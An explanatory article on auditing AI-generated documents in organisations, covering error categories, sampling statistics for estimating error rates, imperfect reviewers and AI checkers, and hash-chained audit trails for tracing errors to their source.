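# Auditing AI-generated output: methods and organisational accountability

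## What it means to audit work produced by AI

An audit is a planned examination of a body of work and how it was made and checked, ending in a documented conclusion. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that the auditor works from evidence and is independent of whoever did the work. The practice is very old. Landowners had auditors examine the accounts of the stewards who ran their estates, and Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, mention state auditors as far back as the Greek city states and the kingdoms of Egypt.

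Organisations now use AI systems to draft reports, code, clinical notes and legal filings. An output here is any work that an AI system produced wholly or partly and that someone intends to use. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) start from the fact that outputs arrive faster than people can check them. They want researchers to measure verification cost directly, which is broadly what it takes to establish whether an output is right, including the wait until the truth is known.

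Auditing AI output means checking whether the AI-generated documents an organisation has sent out were correct. The term "AI audit" usually has a different meaning. Verma and colleagues use it for audits of AI systems, such as the one in which the news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies it to outsiders' verification of the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. A system could pass both of these audits and still produce incorrect documents, for instance because an employee gave it last year's figures.

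### Testing, review and audit

A hypothetical organisation issues 10,000 AI-drafted documents a month, such as letters and short reports to its clients. Its error figures below are also invented. It can check the work in three ways, which people often confuse.

An organisation can test an AI tool before anyone uses it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, includes such testing in what its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) calls certification. How much a test proves depends on how demanding it is. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks from financial services on four AI models in three set-ups, making 72 combinations. Of these, 57 could pass a demonstration, meaning they got everything right in one run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which included 99 per cent accuracy across all cases and three repeat runs,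 the same answer to the same input, and citations that appeared in the source. The stricter standard is one practitioner's opinion of what a regulated firm needs, and most of the test documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones. Still, one good run can't show whether the next would match it. Even a tool that meets the stricter standard has only done so on test documents, not on the documents clients receive.

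In review, a person or system checks an individual output before it is used. Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 documents a month with AI, and 4 per cent of them (the error rate) contain at least one error of the kind it cares about. That makes 400 bad documents a month. Suppose also that reviewers read every document and find 60 per cent of the bad ones (their catch rate), while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the good ones (their false alarm rate). They send back 240 bad documents and 480 good ones. The other 160 bad documents go out to clients, and the reviewers' records don't show how many there were.

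Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors for reasons that have little to do with their competence. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have seen it in aviation and in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. It leads people to miss problems that the system failed to flag and to act on advice that is wrong. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result.

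An audit covers the whole month's documents and the testing and review behind them, so an auditor can estimate how many bad documents got through. The auditor may be the organisation's own staff, a client who buys the documents, or a regulator or certification body. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international standard on the subject, calls these first-, second- and third-party audits respectively. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend to trust first-party audits less, partly because organisations seldom publish the results.

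### How an AI draft differs from a junior employee's

Auditing AI drafts differs in several ways from checking the work of a capable beginner, which professions already know how to do.

The obvious difficulty in auditing AI output is its volume. In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, Bara (2026) points out that a system can generate a 20-page report in seconds, while a person needs hours to validate it. At half an hour per document, our organisation would need 5,000 hours of review a month, or about 33 full-time reviewers. When employees wrote the documents, they knew the cases and could check each other's work. An organisation that no longer needs these writers may also lose its best reviewers.

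A beginner who doesn't understand a contract usually writes about it badly, so an experienced manager learns to slow down at clumsy paragraphs. AI text is fluent whether or not the content is sound, so managers lose that warning. In *HAIF*, Bara argues that polished output therefore gets less scrutiny when it needs more. This is plausible, but the paper is a design proposal with no field data.

Errors also repeat. A beginner who misreads a fee threshold gets a letter or two wrong. If the threshold is wrong in the prompt (the standard instructions the AI tool receives for every letter), every letter that depends on it is wrong, and all of them look equally professional. A weakness in the model can have the same effect. One model in Ahuja's tests scored 93 per cent over all tasks but 32 per cent on reconciliation, which means checking whether a closing balance follows from an opening balance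 and a list of transactions. An organisation that used this model for reconciliations would get bad answers month after month, and the average score would not reveal the problem. However, repeated errors are easier to notice in a sample, and one correction can stop them all.

Finally, a junior employee can usually explain where a number came from, but a model prompted for its reasons afterwards generates a new explanation, which may not match how it produced the number. Kun (2025) argues more broadly in *Can AI be Accountable?* that people often cannot question today's AI, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. Cranefield and Oren want engineers to build software agents that can take part in such exchanges, for example by deciding during a task what to store in case someone wants an account later. This is still a research agenda, so in the meantime auditors need an audit trail, which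 is a time-ordered record of the inputs, model versions, steps, checks and approvals behind an output.

### Five kinds of deficient output

The FRC sorts the deficiencies of language models into five kinds. It wrote the list for accounting firms that use AI when auditing company accounts, but the list fits almost any document. To see how the kinds differ, suppose that the minutes of a March board meeting record a worry that the company may fail to meet a condition of its £4 million bank loan. The directors ask the finance director to report back in April. An AI tool then summarises the minutes.

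| Kind | Meaning | What the summary might contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Fabricated information | "The bank has agreed to waive the condition." The minutes mention no such agreement. |
| Omission | Something that should be there is missing | Two paragraphs on the office move and nothing on the loan. |
| Distortion | A wrong meaning, emphasis or implication | "The company has broken the terms of its loan." |
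| Faulty reasoning | An unsupported or illogical conclusion | "The directors took no vote on the loan, so the risk is minor." |
| Inconsistency | A contradiction within the output, or with earlier outputs for no good reason | A loan of £4 million in the first paragraph and £6 million in the last. |

Hallucination is the best-known of these errors because of cases like the invented references in Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government, but it is probably not the hardest to find. A reviewer can catch hallucinations and most distortions by checking each statement in the summary against the minutes. This method misses omissions, because a missing item is not in the summary to be checked. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start with the minutes and decide what the summary should contain. A reader may spot an inconsistency without opening the minutes. Checking every fact can still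 miss faulty reasoning, which takes someone who understands loans to find.

The categories overlap a little. Misattribution, which means attributing a real number or source to the wrong thing, could count as hallucination or distortion, so an auditor has to decide in advance where to count it. The FRC also lists misuse of good output separately. A check of the text alone would not find this kind of error. In the FRC's example, a tool correctly summarises the lease clauses in a set of contracts, and an auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and looks no further.

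### The steps of an audit

Financial and clinical auditors worked out the procedure long before AI, and most of it carries over. The auditor first defines the population, the exact set of outputs that the conclusion will cover. "All documents issued in October" is a different population from "all documents in October's review log", which may contain fewer errors because it leaves out documents that skipped review. *AS 2315*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit sampling, warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor who suspects missing sales therefore starts from the shipping documents. Likewise, an auditor checking whether some clients never got a letter has to start from the client list.

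Next the auditor decides what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. A wrong payment amount should count for more than a misspelt street name. Before seeing any results, the organisation should decide how much of each kind of error it can tolerate. *Guide for Clinical Audit Leads* (Dixon, Pearce and Smith, 2016), written for the English health service, recommends written instructions that spell out exactly how to reach each yes-or-no decision. Where several people collect the data, it also recommends testing whether they agree. Without that test, a change in the error rate may only mean that a stricter person did the counting.

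The auditor then examines every document where even one mistake would be unacceptable, and draws a sample from the rest, giving each document a chance of selection. If 8 of 200 sampled documents are bad, the simplest projection is 4 per cent, or 400 in the month, though the true number could be noticeably higher or lower.

Auditors need to check each sampled document against an independent source, such as the client's file, the public register or the text of the law. A second AI summary of the same file is a poor substitute, since it may contain the same mistake as the first. A similar problem arose in Ahuja's study, where the answer key for one case was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third looked perfect because it agreed with the key. Every automated check passed, and the error was discovered only because one result looked implausible. The PCAOB notes that auditors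 can examine every item and still miss errors if they use an unsuitable procedure or fail to recognise them.

After counting the bad documents, auditors look for the causes. Suppose six of the eight bad documents came from one outdated prompt, one from a badly scanned form, and one from an employee's late edit. The organisation can then find and correct every document that used the outdated prompt, which it could not do from the 4 per cent error rate alone.

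Correction covers both the documents and the process that produced them. Dixon and colleagues want clinicians to act on root causes and then promptly collect data again to see whether the action worked. They also warn about audits that stop once someone has presented the findings.

The last step is a written conclusion. It should give the population, the definition of error, the sample, the results and anything the auditor could not examine. Under the PCAOB's rule for missing paperwork, the auditor assumes that the unexamined items are wrong and checks whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the auditor should look for other evidence.

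### Accountability, liability and audit capacity

An audit may establish that 400 documents were wrong without settling who has to act on that finding. Being accountable for an output means having to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Scholars have never agreed on a definition of accountability. Cranefield and Oren cite a review that found 113 conceptions of it in writing about non-governmental organisations alone. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use language models, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens and lists five elements that must all be present for accountability to exist: an actor, a forum to which the actor answers, standards, a process for explanation, and consequences. In our example these might be the organisation, a client, the contract, a complaints procedure and a refund.

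Liability is narrower than accountability and covers only the legal consequences, such as a duty to pay damages. Either can occur without the other, as when a company settles a claim without ever explaining what went wrong, or an employee has to explain a mistake to a manager but owes no one money.

Audit capacity is the amount of output that an organisation can check properly with its skilled people, time, records and tools. It matters because an organisation can easily make someone accountable on paper for more output than they can check. Bara's first principle is that every AI output should have a named human owner. If our organisation named one person for all 10,000 documents, that person would have 54 seconds for each in a 150-hour month and could explain almost none of the documents they signed.

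Review capacity depends on both staffing and what the tool provides. Ahuja calculated how much output a human must check to keep the remaining errors within 1 per cent. When the tool gave no confidence levels, reviewers had no basis for skipping any answers and had to check everything. When it cited sources and gave a confidence level for each answer, they had to check 49 per cent, although the remaining errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 cases.

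The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (March 2024) describes accountability as a chain in which documentation and access make audits possible, and audits lead to consequences, including liability. An organisation without the capacity to audit cannot explain its errors, and the people it harmed will struggle to prove them. The prospect of consequences also encourages audits, since an organisation that expects none has little reason to pay for auditors.

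Some organisations publish AI output without checking it and disclose that they have done so. The FRC did this with the web version of its AI guidance. A notice at the top states that an AI tool converted the text from PDF, that no human verified it, and that readers should refer to the original for the official version. This is probably reasonable for a free web page when the original is easy to find, but it leaves readers to check the text themselves.

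## How many outputs to check, and what a sample can prove

An auditor who finds 8 bad documents in a random sample of 200 might have found 5 or 12 in another sample from the same month. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value for at least 95 of every 100 samples. For 8 in 200, the interval is about 1.7 to 7.7 per cent, so an organisation that issued 10,000 documents may have sent out between 170 and 770 bad ones.

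The total number of documents hardly affects this range, so a fixed percentage is a poor way to set the size of an audit. A sample of 200 gives almost as precise an estimate for 100,000 documents as for 10,000. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a trade opinion piece, gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week when it adopts AI, while the share that people check falls from 10 to 5 per cent. The weekly sample grows from 100 to 250, so the insurer can estimate its error rate more precisely than before. The article treats the lower share as weaker scrutiny, which is right if the checks are meant to catch individual errors, since more bad decisions now reach customers unread.

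The way an audit counts errors can matter as much as its sample size, and a larger sample would not settle which way to use. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes an audit of 300 numbers, drawn at random from 1,192 that AI systems had added or changed in 40 research drafts. Two AI models, Sonnet and Opus, checked each number against the raw data. They agreed that 13 were wrong (about 4 per cent) and disagreed about another 9. If all 9 were wrong, the rate would be 7 per cent. At least one of the models labelled 85 of the numbers as settings, conventions or not claims. Leaving those out would raise the agreed rate to 6 per cent.

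### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose 1 per cent of documents are bad. A document chosen at random is good with probability 0.99, so n documents are all good with probability 0.99^n. At n = 299 this falls just below 5 per cent. An auditor who checks a random sample of 299 documents and finds nothing wrong can therefore rule out an error rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence.

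For any error rate p, the auditor solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Turned round, this is the "rule of three": after n outputs with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

Ruling out 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 clean documents. At half an hour each, that is about 1,500 hours, or a month's work for ten full-time reviewers, compared with one reviewer for the sample of 299. If the conclusion only has to cover this month's 10,000 documents, about 2,590 clean documents are enough, because the sample is a large share of the population.

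A clean sample gives an upper bound on the rate of bad documents but does not establish the actual rate. An organisation that finds no bad documents in a sample of 299 might have none in the rest of its output, or might have 90. The auditor also cannot turn a failed test into a pass by drawing more documents until the result looks acceptable. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent while tolerating one bad document in the sample, the auditor has to plan for a sample of 473 from the start.

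### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Manufacturers often need a decision about a delivery of parts more than they need an estimate of its quality. They use acceptance sampling, which NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, sets out. In the simplest plan, an inspector checks n items at random and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. An organisation could check 100 documents from each batch and release the batch if at most one is bad. The chance of release is then

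(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99

where the first term is the chance of finding no bad documents and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. The table compares this plan with a slightly larger one.

| True error rate | Released if at most 1 of 100 is bad | Released if at most 3 of 132 are bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 91% | over 99% |
| 1% | 74% | 96% |
| 2% | 40% | 73% |
| 4% | 9% | 22% |
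| 5% | 4% | 10% |

If the organisation accepts a 1 per cent error rate, the smaller plan wrongly holds back 26 per cent of batches with that rate. Quality engineers call this the producer's risk. The consumer's risk is the chance of releasing a batch that is clearly too bad. For batches with a 5 per cent error rate, the smaller plan puts that risk at 4 per cent. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives standard values of 5 per cent for the producer's risk and 10 per cent for the consumer's. Checking 132 documents and allowing up to three bad ones meets both, but it releases more than twice as many batches with a 4 per cent error rate as the smaller plan does.

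Acceptance sampling only works if somebody can deal with the rejected batches. In the classic procedure, inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. Suppose our organisation treats each month as one batch, uses the smaller plan and has a true error rate of 4 per cent. The plan would reject 91 per cent of months, so by NIST's formulas reviewers would check an average of about 9,100 of the 10,000 documents each month. The average error rate of released documents would fall to about 0.35 per cent, assuming that full inspection catches every error. An organisation that samples because it can't check everything doesn't have time for this, so it would probably have to hold the rejected batch, correct the prompt and generate the documents again.

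ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the international standard for such plans, and ISO says it covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods. It requires tighter inspection when quality deteriorates and permits smaller samples or skipping some batches after consistently good results. The standard is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process, and anyone with several processes has to apply it to each separately. The sensible reading for AI output is that two models, or two prompts, are two processes. An organisation with forty prompts would need forty sampling plans, which may cost more than the sampling saves.

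### Reviewers who miss errors

This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in a sampled document. Suppose the reviewer catches only one bad document in three. If the true error rate is 3 per cent, the reviewer would flag 1 per cent of documents, which is the rate that 299 clean documents rule out. The clean sample therefore rules out only a true error rate of 3 per cent or more, and ruling out 1 per cent would take about 900 documents.

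Reviewers also flag good documents by mistake. If e is the true error rate, then

share flagged = (catch rate × e) + (false alarm rate × (1 − e))

and solving for e gives

e = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If reviewers catch 50 per cent of wrong documents, mistakenly flag 5 per cent of correct ones, and flag 8 per cent of all documents, the true error rate is (8 − 5) / (50 − 5), or about 6.7 per cent. In the organisation whose reviewers read all 10,000 documents and sent back 720, the catch rate was 60 per cent and the false alarm rate 5 per cent, so the formula gives (7.2 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 4 per cent, which is the correct figure.

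The correction is fragile because both differences can be small. If the false alarm rate in the first example were 6 per cent instead of 5, the corrected estimate would drop from 6.7 to 4.5 per cent. The correction also increases sampling error. If the 8 per cent came from a sample of 300, the corrected estimate would be uncertain by nearly 7 points either way, even if the organisation knew both rates exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the catch rate minus the false alarm rate alongside any corrected figure, because the correction is unstable when that difference is small.

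To learn the two rates, the organisation needs documents it already knows to be good or bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval for AI checkers that includes the uncertainty in both rates. In one of its examples, the checker has a 70 per cent catch rate and a 10 per cent false alarm rate. With about 200 known cases, the 95 per cent interval is still 10 points wide, however many documents the checker reads. When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so for the reviewers in the first example the best mix is about six known good documents for every known bad one. An organisation that only plants errors would measure just the catch rate, which adds less of the uncertainty. If the organisation needs only a pass or a fail, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a test that limits the risk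 of a false pass while allowing for uncertainty in both rates. The test estimates the rates on a small labelled set and then applies them to the larger unlabelled set.

No formula can estimate the defect rate from a checker that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand in test conversations. The automated gate meant to stop faulty conversations passed all 100 in one batch, while people reading the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The AI checker's comments had mentioned many such problems, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate. The flagged share was zero and the catch rate was about zero, so dividing one by the other gives no usable estimate.

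The rates must also hold for the documents the organisation applies them to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of reviewers' comments to measure how well GPT-5.4 recognised similar comments, then used the results to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. This assumes that the model was equally accurate throughout. Fiedler found that such an assumption failed badly when one AI checker, Mistral Large, marked biology answers from two models. Its catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 38 points on answers from Qwen 2.5, but by only 9 points on answers from Gemma 3, which is little better than guessing. An organisation that measured its checker on one model's drafts and then changed models could correct its figures in the wrong direction.

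### Errors that share a cause

AI errors often come in groups, as with the wrong fee threshold in a prompt. Suppose the tool drafts documents in batches of ten, each batch from one client's file. To save time, the auditor draws 30 batches and reads all ten documents in each. A mistake in the file will probably affect several of the ten, so the second document from a batch tells the auditor less than the first did. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

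1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of documents checked per batch and r is the correlation between errors in the same batch. The correlation is 0 if documents in a batch are no more alike than documents from different batches, and 1 if every batch is entirely good or entirely bad. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 300 documents carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. If all 300 are clean, the auditor can rule out error rates above roughly 5.5 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. Drawing one document from each of 300 batches avoids most of this loss of information, but the auditor has to open 300 client files instead of 30.

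*VeRA* (2026) describes a system that generates new variants of competition mathematics problems. Experts checked 209 variants and found no errors. Treating the variants as independent gives an upper bound of 1.4 per cent on the error rate. But variants in the same family share the program that computes their answers, so one faulty program could make all their answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0 per cent. This is the most cautious estimate, because it assumes that a second variant from a family adds no information.

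If the auditor draws documents one at a time at random from the whole month, the 299-document result holds for that month even when errors share a cause, because the draw itself is random. Shared causes do undermine the result when the auditor draws whole batches. They also matter when the organisation wants to generalise to next month's documents, since next month may bring a different faulty prompt. Prove AI, which sells tools for auditing AI, is therefore only partly right to argue that sampling arithmetic assumes independent errors and so breaks down when errors share a cause.

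Prove AI's example shows a further problem with averages. A firm samples 200 of 40,000 invoices and finds three bad ones, or 1.5 per cent. If all three came from one supplier's invoice layout, the error rate could be close to 100 per cent for that supplier and close to zero for everyone else. The 1.5 per cent would still be a reasonable estimate of the average, but no supplier would have a rate near it. Doubling the random sample would add perhaps three more bad invoices. Checking a dozen invoices from that supplier would quickly show whether most of them are wrong.

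### When some documents matter more

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 documents are consequential, for instance because they refuse a claim or state a legal deadline. A random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. If all 15 are correct, the auditor can rule out an error rate above about 18 per cent among the consequential documents, so up to about 90 of the 500 could still be wrong.

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups and draws a separate sample from each. Taking 150 documents from the 500 consequential ones and 150 from the 9,500 routine ones still means checking 300 in total. If none are bad, the auditor can now rule out a rate of bad documents above about 2 per cent in each group. However, the figure for the routine documents is less precise than before, and the auditor has to weight the results when combining them. If 6 of the 150 consequential documents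 and 3 of the 150 routine ones are bad, the raw rate is 9 in 300, or 3 per cent. Scaling each sample up to its group gives a projected 20 bad documents among the 500 and 190 among the 9,500, or 2.1 per cent of the month's output.

An overall percentage can hide how an organisation has divided its checks. Prove AI points out that checking 0.5 per cent of invoices overall could mean checking 20 per cent of those above $50,000 and about 0.05 per cent of the many small ones, where software may make the most errors because of unusual layouts. That split may be sensible, but a manager who sees only the overall figure would not know that anyone had chosen it.

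Financial auditors often take risk weighting further with monetary-unit sampling, which gives every pound, rather than every document, the same chance of selection. Suppose the AI-drafted documents approve payments of £50 million in total, and the auditor can tolerate misstatements of £500,000. Dividing £500,000 by the factor of three from the clean-sample rule gives a selection interval of about £167,000. The auditor lists the payments, picks a random pound from the first 167,000, and selects the documents containing that pound and every 167,000th pound after it. This selects at most about 300 documents. Any payment above £167,000 is certain to be selected, while a payment of £167 has a 1-in-1,000 chance.

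The method is good at finding overpayments but poor at finding underpayments. A document that approves £50 when the client was owed £50,000 has about a 1-in-3,300 chance of selection. Many AI-generated documents contain no sum of money, so the organisation has to rank their importance some other way. If the AI tool does the ranking, it may put a document it has misinterpreted in the wrong group.

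### Sampling the documents that passed

In litigation, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Lawyers use software to sort the collection and never read most of what it discards. They check a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. Counterbench AI's *QA Sampling for AI-Assisted Review (Simple Math, Defensible Outcomes)*, a short vendor guide, recommends sampling each of the software's categories separately, including the documents marked as not relevant.

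Our organisation can use the same method to estimate how many bad documents its reviewers missed. The auditor can draw 300 documents from the 9,280 that passed review and check them more thoroughly than the reviewers did. Finding 5 bad documents would imply about 155 among the 9,280, so the reviewers would have caught 240 of 395, or 61 per cent. But 5 in 300 is consistent with anything from 50 to 357 missed documents, and so with a catch rate between 40 and 83 per cent.

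In legal review, more than 98 per cent of the documents that pass can be good even when they include 40 per cent of all the bad ones. When errors are rare, most of the documents that pass will be correct even if the reviewers are useless. The auditor should therefore report the catch rate, which is the share of all bad documents that reviewers caught, as well as the error rate among the documents that passed.

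*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the method a formal guarantee by using a random sample of the excluded items to set an upper bound on how many relevant ones the selection system missed. The guarantee holds only if the organisation finalises that system before anyone sees the audit results. A team that adjusts its filter until the sample looks clean has fitted the filter to those documents, and needs a fresh sample to learn whether the results improved for the rest.

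### Adding an AI checker

An AI checker can read all 10,000 documents cheaply, but its raw count of bad ones is unreliable. Prediction-powered inference combines that count with a small random sample that people have checked. In the version that Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, analyse, the estimate is

human error rate in the sample + w × (checker's flag rate overall − checker's flag rate in the sample)

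where w is the weight given to the checker. Suppose the checker catches 70 per cent of bad documents, with 5 per cent false alarms, and flags 7.6 per cent of the month's documents. People check a random 300 and find 15 bad ones, or 5 per cent. In the same 300 the checker flagged 27, or 9 per cent. The sample therefore seems to contain more suspicious documents than the month as a whole, and the human figure is probably a little high.

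The original version of the method sets w to 1, which gives an estimate of 5 + (7.6 − 9), or 3.6 per cent. If the true error rate is 4 per cent, this checker's false alarms then make the variance of the estimate more than 50 per cent larger than if the auditor ignored the checker. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best weight gives a w of about 0.35, which changes the estimate to 4.5 per cent.

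They also give a rule for how much work the checker saves. The number of human checks falls by about R², the squared correlation between the checker's verdicts and the truth. Here R² is 0.23, so the organisation needs about 23 per cent fewer human checks for the same precision. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the same gain as an effective sample size:

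human-checked documents / (1 − R² × (1 − human-checked share))

For 300 human-checked documents out of 10,000, this comes to about 387. Using the checker is therefore equivalent to having a reviewer check 87 more documents, which would take about 43 hours.

The saving shrinks as errors become rarer. With the same checker and a 1 per cent error rate, R² falls to about 0.08, because most flags are false alarms. A better checker helps, and reducing false alarms can help more than catching more errors. At a 4 per cent error rate, raising the catch rate from 70 to 90 per cent lifts R² from 0.23 to 0.36, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 2 per cent lifts it to 0.39.

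Arawjo's simulations suggest that an AI checker is worth using when R² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. He advises having humans check at least 30 randomly chosen items, excluding any that the organisation used to tune the checker. That minimum suits studies that score the quality of every item, but it is far too low for rare errors. If 4 per cent of documents contain errors, a sample of 30 would include about one of them, and the auditor would learn almost nothing about what the checker misses.

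Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the checker judges outputs correctly less often than the model produces correct ones, no unbiased method of this kind can make a random sample checked by people more informative than one twice its size. This limit applies in the example, where the checker judges 94 per cent of documents correctly and 96 per cent of the drafts are correct. Dorner and colleagues found more than a twofold gain only when they used the strongest models of 2024 to judge a much weaker one. However, the limit does not apply when checking is much easier than drafting, as when a program only has to confirm that a quoted sentence appears in its source.

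A checker that barely improves the error-rate estimate can still be good at finding bad documents. The 760 documents that this one flags include about 280 of the 400 bad ones, while 760 chosen at random would include about 30. The organisation should probably read the flagged documents to correct them and a separate random sample to estimate the error rate. Prediction-powered inference treats the human verdicts as correct, so if the people checking the sample miss 40 per cent of the errors, the estimate will be about 40 per cent too low.

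### Single disasters and changed models

If one of the 10,000 documents contains a mistake that could ruin a client, a random sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to check 9,500 documents. Estimating an error rate takes roughly the same sample size whether the population is large or small, but finding a fixed number of bad documents requires checking a fixed share of the population.

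The same problem occurs within a single long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much a reviewer learns from checking a few claims in a text and finding them all true. If 2 of a text's 10 claims are false and the reviewer checks 5 at random, the text passes 22 per cent of the time. With 2 false claims among 80, it passes the same check 88 per cent of the time. If the reviewer initially thinks a text is equally likely to be sound or to have two false claims, a pass raises the probability that it is sound to 82 per cent for the short text but only 53 per cent for the long one. To reach 80 per cent, the reviewer would have to check 40 of the 80 claims. The paper's simulations matched these calculations, as expected, because they used texts built from labelled claims and assumed a reviewer who never errs. Real reviewers can do better than random checking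 if they know which claims are risky, and worse if they misjudge the claims they check.

Sampling can't replace a full check of documents in which a single mistake would be unacceptable. Even a full check protects only against the kinds of disaster the organisation has thought of.

A sample is also evidence only about the process that produced it. While that process stays the same, an organisation can pool its results. Twelve clean monthly samples of 299 make 3,588 documents and bring the upper bound on the error rate below 0.1 per cent. After a change of model or prompt, the earlier results can no longer be pooled with new ones, because the old documents are not a random sample of what the organisation now sends out. Insurance Thought Leadership sensibly recommends extra checking after any material change to a model, its data or the type of work, regardless of the audit schedule. Some changes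 come from the model's supplier, and the organisation may not hear about them in time. If a prompt changes two-thirds of the way through a month, a clean sample of 299 spread evenly over that month includes about 100 documents from the new prompt. Those 100 are enough to rule out an error rate of 3 per cent. The other 199 came from the old prompt, so they are not evidence about the documents that will go out next month.

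## Records that let an error be traced to its source

An organisation that changes a prompt partway through a month needs a record of when the change took effect to divide its audit sample correctly. It needs the same kind of record to trace any error the audit finds. A sample can show that about 4 per cent of documents are wrong, but not why, because a wrong figure looks the same whether it came from the client's file, the prompt, the model or a colleague's late edit.

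The provenance of a claim or number is the record of where it came from. Generating the document again is a poor way to recover provenance, because a model can answer the same request differently, and the supplier may have replaced the model since. The organisation therefore has to record provenance when it produces the document.

| Record | What an auditor can establish from it |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt, including standard instructions | Whether the instructions were wrong, and which other documents they affected |
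| Source material, in the version the tool received | Whether the error was already in the client's file |
| Model, version and settings | Whether errors began with a change of model |
| Tool calls, such as searches and calculations, with their results | Whether the tool fetched the wrong data or misread the right data |
| Intermediate results | The step at which a correct figure became a wrong one |
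| Edits | Whether a person introduced the error |
| Checks, and what each one compared | Whether any check covered this kind of error |
| Sign-off | Who approved the document, and what they had in front of them |

An error is easier to trace when the records include the inputs to each step as well as what the system wrote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 220 failed runs from three systems of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as web search. An AI model that read the complete records named the exact step responsible for the failure in 30 per cent of runs. This fell to 19 per cent without the inputs to each step, and to 17 per cent without the description of the system and its prompts as well. Even with the complete records, the model was wrong about the step more often than not.

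### An append-only audit trail

Many organisations already hold much of this information, but in different places. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an imaginary bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators want to know which version of the model was live that day, which prompt template it used and who had approved it. They have to piece the answers together from configuration files, software logs and email threads. (Deloitte likewise had to reconstruct its citation errors after the fact.)

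Ojewale and colleagues propose a single log that people and software can add to but not rewrite. Small programs attached to the organisation's existing tools add an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as a new model going live or someone editing a prompt template. The log also includes human decisions, such as approvals, waivers of a normal control under stated conditions, and attestations, for example that the organisation has a licence for its data. Each decision has an owner, a reason and a scope.

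Every entry contains the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. It also contains a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text and that changes completely if anyone alters a character. The program computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

hash of entry 41 = SHA-256(entry 41 + hash of entry 40)

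A log can chain its entries by computing each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash, using a standard function such as SHA-256. If someone later backdates an approval in entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41's hash, and a program that recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

The chain alone doesn't stop an insider who controls the whole file. They could change entry 40 and recompute every later hash, or delete the last twenty entries, and the chain would still be consistent. To prevent this, the organisation has to regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control. Ojewale and colleagues list external timestamping services and cryptographic signatures among the stronger options.

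With such a log, the bank's investigators could filter by deployment and date to get a timeline of versions, settings and approvals. They would still have to interview staff and read the conversation to learn why this customer got bad advice. The proposal comes with working demonstration software, but nobody has yet tested whether organisations that use it find the causes of errors faster.

The demonstration software also shows that protecting privacy can make errors harder to trace. For each request to the model, it stores hashes of the request and response, plus an optional short preview. This protects customers, but a hash can only confirm that a text someone already has is the original, and cannot be used to recover a lost prompt. An organisation that wants to trace wrong figures also has to keep the full text, presumably in a separate store that has tighter access and that the audit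 trail can link to.

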